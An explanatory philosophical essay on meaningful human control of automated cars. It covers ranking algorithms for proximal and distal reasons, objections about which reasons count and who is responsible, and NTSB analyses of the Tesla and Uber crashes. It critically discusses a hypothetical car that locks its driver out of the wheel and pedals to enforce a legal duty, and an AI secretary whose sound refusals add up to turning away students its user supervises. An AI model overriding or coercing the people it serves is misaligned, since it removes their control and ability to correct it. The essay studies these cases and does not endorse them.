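A reason's place in the ranking, from proximal to distal, depends on time and complexity. An intention to brake is usually closer in time to the braking than a plan to go home is. It also does not usually break down into anything simpler, while going home consists of many turns, lane changes and adjustments of speed. People can hold a distal reason without any of the proximal ones that would carry it out. For example, a train passenger plans to reach a certain city without forming any intention about the train's speed.

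The ranking depends only on the relative distance of the reasons, so a constant delay does not change it. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. But if every reason takes 14 minutes longer to have its effect, the intention to steer is still closer to the vehicle's movement than the plan for the expedition is.

Delays in automated driving are rarely constant, however. Suppose an engineer decided three years ago how hard a car should brake for a stationary object, and a passenger decided this morning to collect two children, stop at a shop and avoid the motorway. The engineer's reason is older but simpler, so it is more distal by time and less distal by complexity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't explain how to combine the two measures into one proximity value. This matters because they use the scale to settle conflicts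 as well as to list reasons.

### The two-rule algorithm

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer this procedure for a highly automated car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

If we number the reasons from 1, the most proximal, to *n*, the most distal, rule 1 removes every reason that conflicts with a higher-numbered one, and rule 2 selects the lowest-numbered reason left. Reason *n* is never removed because no reason has a higher number, so the car always has a reason to respond to. When there are no conflicts, the car follows the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

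They illustrate the procedure with two stories about neighbours driving home on the same foggy winter night. Lucy dislikes technology and drives her expensive car herself. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, but her car swerves gently round it, and she pulls over to see what has happened. John reaches the same wreck with the autopilot on after a long day at work. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it.

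| Moment | Most proximal reason | Conflicting distal reason | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy sets off | To drive the car herself | None, as no law forbids it | Lets her drive |
| Lucy nears the wreck | To keep straight on | Her plan to get home safely | Swerves round the wreck |
| Lucy has passed it | To pull over and check | None | Lets her pull over |
| John has passed it | To go home without stopping | The legal duty to help | Slows and starts to pull over |
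| John grabs the wheel and accelerates | To drive away | The legal duty to help | Disables the wheel and pedals, and stops |

The car then calls the emergency services, and a recorded voice tells John to put on his safety vest and offer help.

Lucy's swerve is easier to accept because her own plan overrides her mistaken intention, and she would presumably approve of the swerve afterwards. In John's case, someone else's reason overrides both his immediate intention and his plan for the evening. The algorithm treats the two cases alike, although the car is assisting Lucy and coercing John.

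In Lucy's story, the car's response also depends on what counts as a "conflict". Driving by hand in dense fog makes her less likely to get home safely, so her plan arguably conflicts from the start with her wish to drive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the greater safety of automated driving matters only if somebody's more distal reason makes it matter, such as a government's ban on manual driving in those conditions. But Lucy's plan to get home safely is itself a more distal reason than her wish to steer. The car can leave her at the wheel only if a small risk does not count as a conflict and an imminent collision does. Somebody has to set that threshold, and it would probably affect Lucy's freedom more than the two rules would.

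Read literally, rule 1 also lets an overridden reason block other reasons. Suppose a delivery driver has an accident and wants to pull into a particular lay-by. Her employer's standing instruction is never to stop on the way, but the law requires her to stop. Rule 1 would block her choice of lay-by because it conflicts with the employer's instruction, even though the law overrides that instruction. The car would still stop, but its software would determine where. A better rule would ignore conflicts with reasons that a more distal reason has already overridden.

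### Whether distal reasons should always prevail

Under the two rules, any distal reason can override any more proximal one, even when the distal reason is trivial and the proximal one is important. The law therefore overrides the driver's choice whenever they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say this policy favours safety over individual freedom and flexibility. They say that other algorithms could give drivers more control by putting some proximal reasons first, and that they are not advocating cars like John's. Their general claim is only that a car under meaningful human control should respond to some of its driver's distal reasons and some of other people's, as reflected in moral and legal norms. Which reasons it should respond to is a normative question on which they expect reasonable people to disagree.

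This concession is right, because a reason's closeness to an action doesn't show how important the reason is. Bratman's account gives some reason for a person's plans to constrain their own passing intentions, since people who keep abandoning their plans will achieve little, but it gives no reason for a legislator's plans to constrain John's. The law's claim on John depends on the authority of the legislature and the needs of the people in the wreck, not on how close the law is to his action.

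*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how specialists rank reasons, drawn from 18 people who work on automated vehicles, 12 in academia and six in industry. They were asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and their answers fell into 13 categories that broadly fitted the scale. Moral reasons mostly belonged to policymakers and the public, while reasons about particular manoeuvres mostly belonged to road users and passengers. But designers appeared at every level, and efficiency could concern route planning or a single overtaking manoeuvre. The fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the scale's levels to code the answers.

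When reasons conflicted, including in a case about overtaking a cyclist, the specialists consistently put safety first and mostly accepted that a car could break traffic law for a good enough reason. Suryana and colleagues conclude that designers need flexible ways of ranking reasons, and that a fixed hierarchy would be hard to implement. The answers of eighteen people recruited through professional networks cannot settle what priority the law should have, but they do suggest that an algorithm that always gives the law a veto would often behave in ways experts consider unreasonable.

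Researchers have since proposed alternatives to a fixed ranking. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives each person's reasons a weight and penalises any weighting that ignores somebody completely, so a policymaker's reasons can count for more without acting as a veto. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which applies the distinction between proximal and distal reasons to AI agents, treats reasons as defaults that further facts can override. A solid centre line would then be a reason to stay in lane, but that reason might no longer apply if a fallen tree blocked the lane. This seems closer than a fixed ranking to how sensible drivers think, but it makes the car's behaviour harder to predict and test.

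The distinction is useful even without the ranking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI secretary that declines a professor's meetings for reasons that are sound in each case, but over a week turns away mostly students, whom the professor is committed to supervising. Automated cars could fail in a similar way. Each car might have a good reason to take a short cut through a residential street, but together they could fill it with traffic that the city had meant to keep out. Checking one manoeuvre at a time would not reveal this failure.

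### Whether a car has to recognise reasons

One objection is that no car can do what John's did, because recognising reasons and the conflicts between them takes an understanding of meaning that machines may lack for some time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that this misunderstands tracking, since people elsewhere in the system can recognise some of these reasons and conflicts, and designers can make the technology responsive to reasons in advance.

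This reply works well where designers can foresee the conflict. A speed limiter responds to a legislator's reasons without representing them, and a speed bump does so without any electronics. The reply works less well for the two-rule algorithm. John's car has to detect a wreck in fog, infer that somebody may need help, and distinguish a fleeing driver from one making room for an ambulance. Nobody else in the system can do this in the seconds available. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write elsewhere in the paper that designers must be able to build systems that recognise, navigate and prioritise reasons. The objection therefore fails against the tracking condition in general but has some force against their example.

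It has less force now than in 2019. *CARE-Drive* (2026) provides a way to test whether vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, change their driving decisions in response to explicit human reasons. But a car that usually recognises reasons may still be dangerous if it disables the steering wheel, because the driver cannot correct its mistakes.

### How more automation can mean more control

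Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reject the common assumption that control passes from the driver to the machine as automation increases. A level 2 car that obeys every touch of the wheel and pedals seems fully under control if we consider only the driver's proximal reasons, to which it responds as well as an ordinary car does. But a driver who switches on the automation intends both to stop steering for a while and to arrive safely. In their analysis of the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car let the driver stop steering but could not keep him safe once he had done so.

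They call this a control gap because the driver has stopped carrying out his own general intentions and the car does not reliably carry them out for him. A more capable car could have detected the lorry, or noticed that the driver was not responding to warnings and stopped in the emergency lane. Either ability would have made the car more responsive to what the driver wanted. More automation can therefore increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the system more responsive to the relevant reasons.

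The argument is convincing for tracking, but the proviso is essential. A taxi that drove perfectly but ignored a passenger's request to stop would be highly automated without being under the passenger's control. Greater automation may also weaken tracing, because people who rarely need to intervene have fewer chances to learn what their car cannot do. The argument supports giving cars more ability, which is different from giving them more authority. Lucy's car, for example, can drive itself, but she is at the wheel for most of her journey. Locking John out of his controls would need a separate justification based on his duties to other people.

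### Coordination in mixed traffic

John's conflict with the accident victims is unusual, but cars, cyclists and pedestrians often get in each other's way. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) extended the account to city streets, where automated cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The paper describes two problems. People and automated cars have trouble recognizing each other's intentions, especially when cars from different makers drive differently. People may also exploit cautious software, for example by stepping into the road knowing that an automated car will stop.

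The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids compared three ways of improving coordination between automated and conventional cars. Mecacci and colleagues apply these to all road users and list the values each approach puts at risk.

| Strategy | Example | Values at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make automated cars behave more like people | A car exceeds the speed limit where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability and responsibility |
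| Make people behave more like automated cars | Speed limiters, alcohol locks, or wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice and privacy |
| Settle for partial automation | The car hands difficult situations to its driver | Innovation, safety, productivity and leisure |

They argue that most of these drawbacks are failures of control. When a manufacturer programs cars to speed as people do, it in effect legalises speeding, which moves control over the rules of the road from the legislature to an unelected company. A human driver may be justified in breaking a rule, but only if doing so is necessary and proportionate to the danger, and the driver remains answerable to a court. A car that merely copies common habits meets none of these conditions.

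Speed limiters and warning devices take control from road users, who no longer interpret the rules and decide for themselves whether to obey them. Pedestrians may also have to give up freedom or safety for a technology they did not choose. Partial automation gives drivers operational control, but often when they are poorly placed to use it. If they then crash, the manufacturer may be able to blame them for failing at a task that few people could have performed.

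Describing these losses as failures of control is useful for democracy, autonomy and responsibility, because it shows who has lost the power to make a decision and who has gained it. It is less useful for the others. For example, it adds little to say that a commuter who loses an hour of reading because she has to watch the road lacks control. Mecacci and colleagues claim only that lack of control is part of the cause, which is about as much as the argument supports.

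### Sharing control at a zebra crossing

Their own proposal is to design the whole traffic system to respond to as many people's reasons as possible. They illustrate it with a zebra crossing and four levels of people. Level 1 is pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, level 2 is drivers and passengers, level 3 is vehicle designers, and level 4 is the road authority, which stands for society and its laws. The system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons respect those of the levels above, ignoring any higher level that does not itself respect the levels above it. This exception fixes the gap in the earlier algorithm, which let a defeated reason block others.

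Normally, cars stop when a pedestrian steps onto the crossing. If a driver refuses to stop, the car rejects the driver's commands and stops anyway, because the refusal breaks the law and so cannot count against the pedestrian. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing to hold up traffic, priority passes to the people in the cars. They may honk, steer carefully round the pedestrian or let the car follow its standard program, but the law still forbids them to hurt anyone.

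Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the system's behaviour, so the proximity scale does not explain why pedestrians come first. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative decision, made because pedestrians are more vulnerable and suffer more from a lack of control. The decision is sensible, but it confirms that proximity alone can't rank people's claims.

They also consider the objection that pedestrians always want cars to go slowly, so drivers would never be free to choose their speed. They answer that pedestrians value other things besides safety, and that the system could allow some speeding where the danger is low. But this answer relies on weighing values against each other, which their rule does not do. It also conflicts with level 4, because speeding is illegal unless the road authority raises the limit.

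Mecacci and colleagues present the crossing as a sketch, and say that further research must establish how such a system should behave and what is technically possible. The system would have to recognise when somebody has stopped respecting other people's reasons, but a person obstructing traffic on purpose may look much like one who is ill or confused. Mecacci and colleagues suggest that clever physical design could reduce the need for such judgements.

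The tracing condition creates a further difficulty because, according to Mecacci and colleagues, designers must ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. They propose educating pedestrians to deal with automated traffic, and regard this as a burden that comes with sharing control more widely. But a car must stop for a six-year-old on a crossing, who knows nothing about automated cars and bears no responsibility for them. It can stop in response to society's reasons for protecting children, which keeps the child safe without making the child one of the system's controllers. The same is probably true of most adult pedestrians, few of whom will ever learn how the cars around them work.

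## Objections about which reasons count and who is responsible

An automated car can slow down near a school because children are about to cross, or speed up because its driver is impatient. In both cases the car responds to a reason, but "reason" means something different in each. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argued that the tracking condition is ambiguous between these two meanings, and that resolving the ambiguity makes it harder to use tracking to show who is responsible for what a car does.

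### The reasons people act on and the reasons they have

A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act. On Donald Davidson's influential account, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody notices it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it doesn't rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge which actions those facts favour.

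Delft researchers had mostly written about motivating reasons. In a 2018 paper on convoys of lorries, Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" to mean "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale does not remove the ambiguity, because a plan for a whole career can rest on a mistake as easily as an intention to turn left.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because it is based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which is about such reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, which are motivating reasons. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that the addict is not in control, because they cannot act on the good reasons for stopping.

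This seems right, though some philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons depend on what the person wants. Veluwenkamp points out that many of these philosophers mean what the person would want under ideal conditions, so a car that followed its driver's actual wishes would still be tracking the wrong thing.

To see the difference in a car, suppose that Mara is driving past a school where the limit is 50 km/h.

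| Situation | Mara's motivating reason | What the normative reasons favour |
|---|---|---|
| She is late for a haircut, and children are leaving the school | To arrive on time by driving at 70 | Driving at 50 or slower |
| The hairdresser has cancelled, but she has not seen the message | To arrive on time by driving at 70 | Not hurrying at all |
| The road is empty and her passenger is bleeding badly, but she fears a fine | To avoid a fine by driving at 50 | Probably driving faster |

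A car that tracked Mara's motivating reasons would speed past the children, hurry to a cancelled appointment and dawdle on the way to hospital.

Kozlovski objects that a car should sometimes go along with bad reasons. It seems sensible for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, but it is doubtful that it should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, even if he will gamble away his child's college fund there. One solution, which Kozlovski takes from other researchers, is a "moral operational design domain" that limits which reasons a car considers. For instance, the car might stay off lawns except in emergencies but never evaluate a passenger's choice of destination.

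The casino example is less damaging to Veluwenkamp's view than it looks, because an adult's choice of destination is itself a normative reason to go there. The addict is a hard case, since his choice may not be free, but an ordinary passenger's choice still counts as a reason even if he only wants to waste an evening. A car that tracks normative reasons therefore has to take account of what people want, but it can weigh their wishes against other reasons instead of always following them.

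Kozlovski also objects that normative reasons often fail to settle what to do, and this objection is harder to answer. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find that neither is better and that they aren't exactly equal. A smaller version of this problem might arise when a quicker route saves a car's passenger a few minutes but disturbs the people who live along it. Somebody then has to decide how the car will choose, and can't do so on the basis of good reasons alone.

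### Why shared reasons may not show who is responsible

Veluwenkamp's main argument depends on a further distinction, between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A reason is agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. If a man has a reason to visit a woman because she is *his* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If the reason is only that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger if that would produce as much happiness. Classical utilitarians and many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

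The argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. Therefore, the account is incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

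In support of premise 1, Veluwenkamp notes that people demanded meaningful human control because they wanted somebody to be responsible for the harm a machine does, and wanted to know who. A rule that a weapon must minimise casualties might be admirable, but we could not use it to determine whom to blame for an unjust killing. For premise 2, he cites the Delft researchers themselves, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wrote that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who controls it and to what extent.

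Mara's case illustrates premise 3. Suppose her car ignores her request to speed, keeps to 50 km/h and still hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The car was responding to the need to keep children safe. If that is a reason for everybody, it is a reason for Mara, the car's engineers and the city council. A utilitarian would say the same of Mara's reason to be on time, because her frustration counts in everybody's calculations. So the car's tracking of these reasons does not show whether Mara, the engineers or the council controlled it. Motivating reasons would be more informative, because the wish to hurry is a state of Mara's mind alone.

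The problem matters even to people who reject consequentialism, because on almost any moral view, everyone involved with a car has a reason to prevent it from killing a child. Tracking may therefore be least helpful for determining who is responsible in the cases where we most want to know. People can do different things about the same danger, since Mara can brake and the engineers can improve the sensors, but these differences in position and ability fall under the tracing condition, not tracking.

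### Three ways forward

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the account three options:

- **Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.** Many people in the debate already write as if they believed this, but the account would then depend on rejecting a large family of moral theories.
- **Track motivating reasons.** These belong to particular people by definition. But the account could no longer borrow support from theories of individual responsibility, and would need a new justification.
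- **Stop using tracking to attribute responsibility.** Tracking would require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts. Tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

He finds it most plausible to leave responsibility to tracing, and this does seem the best option. We can then ask whether a car responds to the right considerations without first settling whose they are. But this option has a problem that he does not discuss. If the relevant reasons are facts that belong to nobody in particular, a car could satisfy the tracking condition just by behaving well. Only tracing would then make the control *human*, and a single conscientious engineer with no authority over the car might be enough to satisfy the tracing condition as worded in 2018. Anyone who takes this option therefore has more reason to strengthen that condition.

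*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defends the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to people's roles. A professor has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. Even if this reason ultimately rests on something that matters to everybody, it enters her AI secretary's instructions through her role, so the secretary tracks *her* reasons. The paper acknowledges that this answer applies only where somebody has such a role. The driver of a level 2 car has one, as the car's supervisor, but a passenger asleep in a robotaxi hardly does. The answer also relies on facts about who has which role, and tracing could use the same facts directly.

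### Whether a wrongdoer can be in control

Veluwenkamp's reading seems to conflict with the 2018 conclusion that a commander's unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even if they are bad. The commander's desire for an unlawful advantage is only a motivating reason for the attack, or at best a normative reason that much stronger ones outweigh. If tracking requires a system to do what the normative reasons favour, no unlawful attack could be under meaningful human control, and neither could any reckless speeding. That would be an absurd result for an account of responsibility, because deliberate wrongdoers are the people we most clearly hold responsible.

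The conflict disappears if tracking, like Fischer and Ravizza's moderate responsiveness, requires only a capacity to respond to good reasons, not success. Suppose Mara speeds past the school in an old car with no automation. She could have braked for the children, and the car would have slowed down. Together, she and the car could have responded to the normative reasons, which is why we can blame her for ignoring them. Similarly, the commander could have refrained from the attack.

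So Veluwenkamp's reading is compatible with the 2018 verdict on the commander, but not with the 2018 explanation of that verdict. The repair also makes tracking less useful to designers. Mara's old car meets the weaker requirement just as well as a car that prevents speeding, so the requirement gives designers no reason to install a speed limiter. A stricter requirement, that the car do what good reasons favour, would support the limiter but could not explain why a speeding driver is to blame. Delft researchers use tracking both to explain responsibility and to guide design, and these purposes seem to need different standards.

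### Whether the phrase has too many meanings

Another objection is that "meaningful human control" could mean too many things to guide anyone. "Meaningful" might describe the people, who need the right abilities and training, or the control, which must be more than a formality. The people might be drivers, designers, governments or anyone the car affects. For example, a cyclist who can no longer catch a driver's eye at a junction has lost some control over her own safety, although she never controlled the car. People might control the car's movements, the data used to train it or the decision to allow it on a particular street.

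This is a fair complaint about policies that use the phrase without explaining it. It is weaker against the Delft account, because that account's two conditions give the phrase a specific meaning and already cover designers and governments. The different meanings are still useful as a list of questions. A company that describes its robotaxis as under human control should be able to say who those humans are and what each of them controls.

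### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

A more radical objection is that the account addresses the wrong problem. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that there are no responsibility gaps, because when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give this argument in steps. They say a responsibility gap exists if an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but we cannot blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, we must be able to attribute it, and the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself.

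Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why responsibility gaps seem to exist. We may overlook the possibility that a terrible crash is a blameless accident, as when the sun dazzles a careful driver. We may also overlook indirect blame. Negligent engineers, like a drunk driver, may be to blame for an earlier choice, even though they were nowhere near the driverless car when it crashed. Finally, people often ask how much they would blame a human adult who did what the machine did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, because neither the child nor the machine is a moral agent.

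The points about accidents and indirect blame are good, but the contradiction depends on how one defines a gap. Santoni de Sio and colleagues define it more loosely, as a situation where automation makes it difficult or impossible to attribute responsibility to people. Such a situation involves no contradiction and might arise if a crash resulted from the work of several companies that each did their part reasonably, with nobody in charge of the whole.

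The Delft researchers' *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already rejected "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. The paper predates the argument from contradiction but suggests a reply to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are concerned with blame, only one of the four kinds of responsibility that the Delft researchers want to secure. We might find someone to blame for every crash and still lack the other three. Kozlovski describes the Delft framework as neutral on whether responsibility gaps are possible, but says it still aims to establish clear lines of responsibility.

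In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp refines his earlier position by proposing to replace the single concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This seems better than denying that gaps exist, because not knowing who is responsible and lacking adequate control of a machine call for different remedies.

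Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine's control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risk. (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the same term in a different sense when they analysed the 2016 Tesla crash.) Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, and meaningful human control is one of four ways to do so. The others are making artificial agents into moral agents, safety engineering and social control.

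They therefore keep meaningful human control but treat it as a means to acceptable risk. This changes which cars are satisfactory, since a car with an excellent safety record might have no control gap and still fail the tracing condition, while one with a well-informed and conscientious person answerable for it might still crash too often. Judging cars by risk alone is simpler, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and we would want to know who answers for that decision.

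### People as supervisors

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) argued that many worries about responsibility gaps come from imagining that machines act independently. An automated car has limited agency because it pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals, supervise the car, and can stop or update it. Nyholm compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the raking, but the two act together under the parent's authority. Similarly, if an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery, we hold the adult responsible.

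Unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it causes, even though they could not predict that harm.

The responsible supervisor may be in the car or elsewhere. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. After the fatal Tesla crash that May, Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds it sensible to hold users responsible if they actively supervise the car and would take over when necessary. If the engineers monitor the car and update it according to their own judgement, they seem more responsible. In many privately owned cars both are true, because the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there.

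For such cases Nyholm suggests asking, among other things, who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. The question about preferences is close to the tracking condition, and the one about understanding is close to the tracing condition. But the Delft conditions are more demanding in that tracing depends on what a person understands or could have understood, as well as on their role. A level 2 driver has the role of supervisor whether or not they are able to supervise, so the role alone doesn't justify blaming them.

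*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019), a reply to Nyholm, argues that worries about gaps are still justified when several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. This is a serious difficulty for the comparison with a parent and child, because a car's owner, its software supplier and the road authority may all influence a journey without having agreed to do anything together. Nyholm had already called such cases very difficult, and accepted that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. He did not try to settle which of the people involved is most responsible.

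### How much control makes a person how responsible

The Delft theory does not settle this either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, so one person may have more control over a car than another. But the theory has no rule for converting a degree of control into a degree of responsibility. Calvert and colleagues came close to such a rule in their 2018 paper on lorries, which held drivers fully responsible for a vehicle to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. This seems too strong, because a car might respond perfectly to its driver's intentions after its maker had misled the driver about when it would brake.

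Blame is harder still to assign when control is partial. Suppose Mara's car responds to most of her intentions but not all, and she understands most of its limits but not the one that leads to a crash. We can use the two conditions to identify what was missing, but not to decide whether she deserves most of the blame, half of it or none. We also cannot assume that her blame and the engineers' must add up to a fixed total, since two people who plan a robbery together may both be fully responsible for it. A court dividing the damages between Mara and the carmaker would need a further principle to set each share.

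## What crash investigations show

Crash investigators have to find out what a car detected and what its driver knew, which philosophers can stipulate. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three crashes of partially automated cars and concludes that none of the cars was under meaningful human control. It relies on early official documents for the first two crashes and on police statements in the press for the third. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has published final reports on the first two, and its findings change parts of the paper's analysis.

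### Three crashes and one verdict

The table gives the facts as Calvert and colleagues understood them, before any correction.

| | Tesla and lorry, Florida, May 2016 | Uber test car and pedestrian, Arizona, March 2018 | Tesla and parked police car, California, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Tesla driver died | Pedestrian died | Tesla driver had minor injuries |
| Stated role of the person | Watch the road constantly, ready to act | Stay attentive and intervene if the system failed | Watch the road constantly, ready to act |
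| What the car did | Did not detect the lorry, warn or brake | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact but did not brake | Unknown; it may have followed unclear road markings |
| What the person did | No recorded action | Was distracted, and braked less than a second before impact | Unknown |
| Tracking | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Tracing | Not met by driver or designers | Not met by operator or designers | Not met by driver or designers |

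They argue that the tracking condition was not met. There are moral, social and legal reasons for a car to brake or swerve when it is about to hit something. Neither the three cars nor the people in them braked or swerved in time, so the combined system of car and driver did not respond to those reasons.

Calvert and colleagues assess the tracing condition by considering drivers and designers in turn. They argue that drivers need practical ability as well as factual knowledge to appreciate what a system can do. Research on attention suggests that people who only monitor a machine become less aware of their surroundings and react late. They therefore doubt that the drivers met this first part of the condition, although the drivers should have realised that others might blame them for a crash.

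The designers, by contrast, evidently knew the limits of their systems, since manufacturers had said publicly that their cars could not cope with every situation and needed supervision. But many companies had also used disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences, and Calvert and colleagues infer from this that designers had only a limited sense of their own responsibility. The people who knew the limits were again not the people who accepted responsibility, as in the example of the carmaker whose engineers knew that their system missed cyclists at dusk.

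Disclaimers are weak evidence about a company's designers, because a disclaimer states the company's legal position and an engineer there may still worry about the cars' safety. To apply the tracing condition to designers, we need evidence of what people inside the company knew and what they did about it. The NTSB collected some of this evidence in the Uber case.

### The Tesla and the lorry

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a Florida highway with a 65 mph limit when a lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

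Calvert and colleagues wrote that an impaired sensor appeared to have caused the problem. But the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reported that no mechanical system had failed. Tesla had not designed the car to identify traffic crossing its path, which is a more basic limitation than mistaking a white trailer for the sky. The car's data held no sign that it had registered the lorry as an object of any kind.

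The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also investigated. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) covered 43,781 Teslas. According to the NTSB, NHTSA found no defect in the design of their crash-avoidance systems. On a test track, the Tesla's emergency braking prevented most rear-end collisions, but neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic.

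The NTSB's reconstruction also provides details about the driver that Calvert and colleagues had to list as unknown. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. He and the lorry driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The investigators concluded that he was inattentive but could not determine why. Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on limited-access roads, and this road was not one. The car had the map data to recognise the type of road, but Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph.

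The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, which it listed first, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed the Tesla driver to disengage for so long. Calvert and colleagues leave the lorry driver out of the Delft analysis because they define the system as one vehicle and its driver. This definition is narrower than the usual Delft one and makes the crash look more like a pure failure of control over the Tesla than it was.

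Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the driver wanted both to give up the wheel and to arrive safely, and that Tesla had not designed the car to notice the conflict between these wishes. The recorded data complicate this reading. The car displayed a message seven times telling the driver to hold the wheel, and six of those times it also sounded a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so he must have touched the wheel each time. If he had not, Autopilot would eventually have stopped the car in its lane.

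Tesla had therefore built in a check for roughly this conflict, but it measured force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB concluded was a poor substitute for evidence of attention. A driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, and each touch restarted the sequence of warnings. The car relied on wheel force to recognise an attentive driver, much as the classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are right that the car failed to respond to the driver's wish to arrive safely, but the remedy is a better way of detecting inattention, since the car already had a procedure for acting on it.

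### The Uber test car and the pedestrian

The Uber crash happened at 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo hit her at 39 mph. Uber was testing software meant to drive the car by itself along a mapped route, with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Calvert and colleagues classed the car as level 2, but it was a prototype of a more automated vehicle with a trained tester aboard, so conclusions about the tester may not apply to private owners.

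Calvert and colleagues wrote that the car had detected the pedestrian, treated her as an anomaly and ignored her. NTSB investigators reconstructed a different sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
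| 5.2 | The software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised a bicycle in the car's path and an emergency, and suppressed braking for one second |
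| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its engineers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

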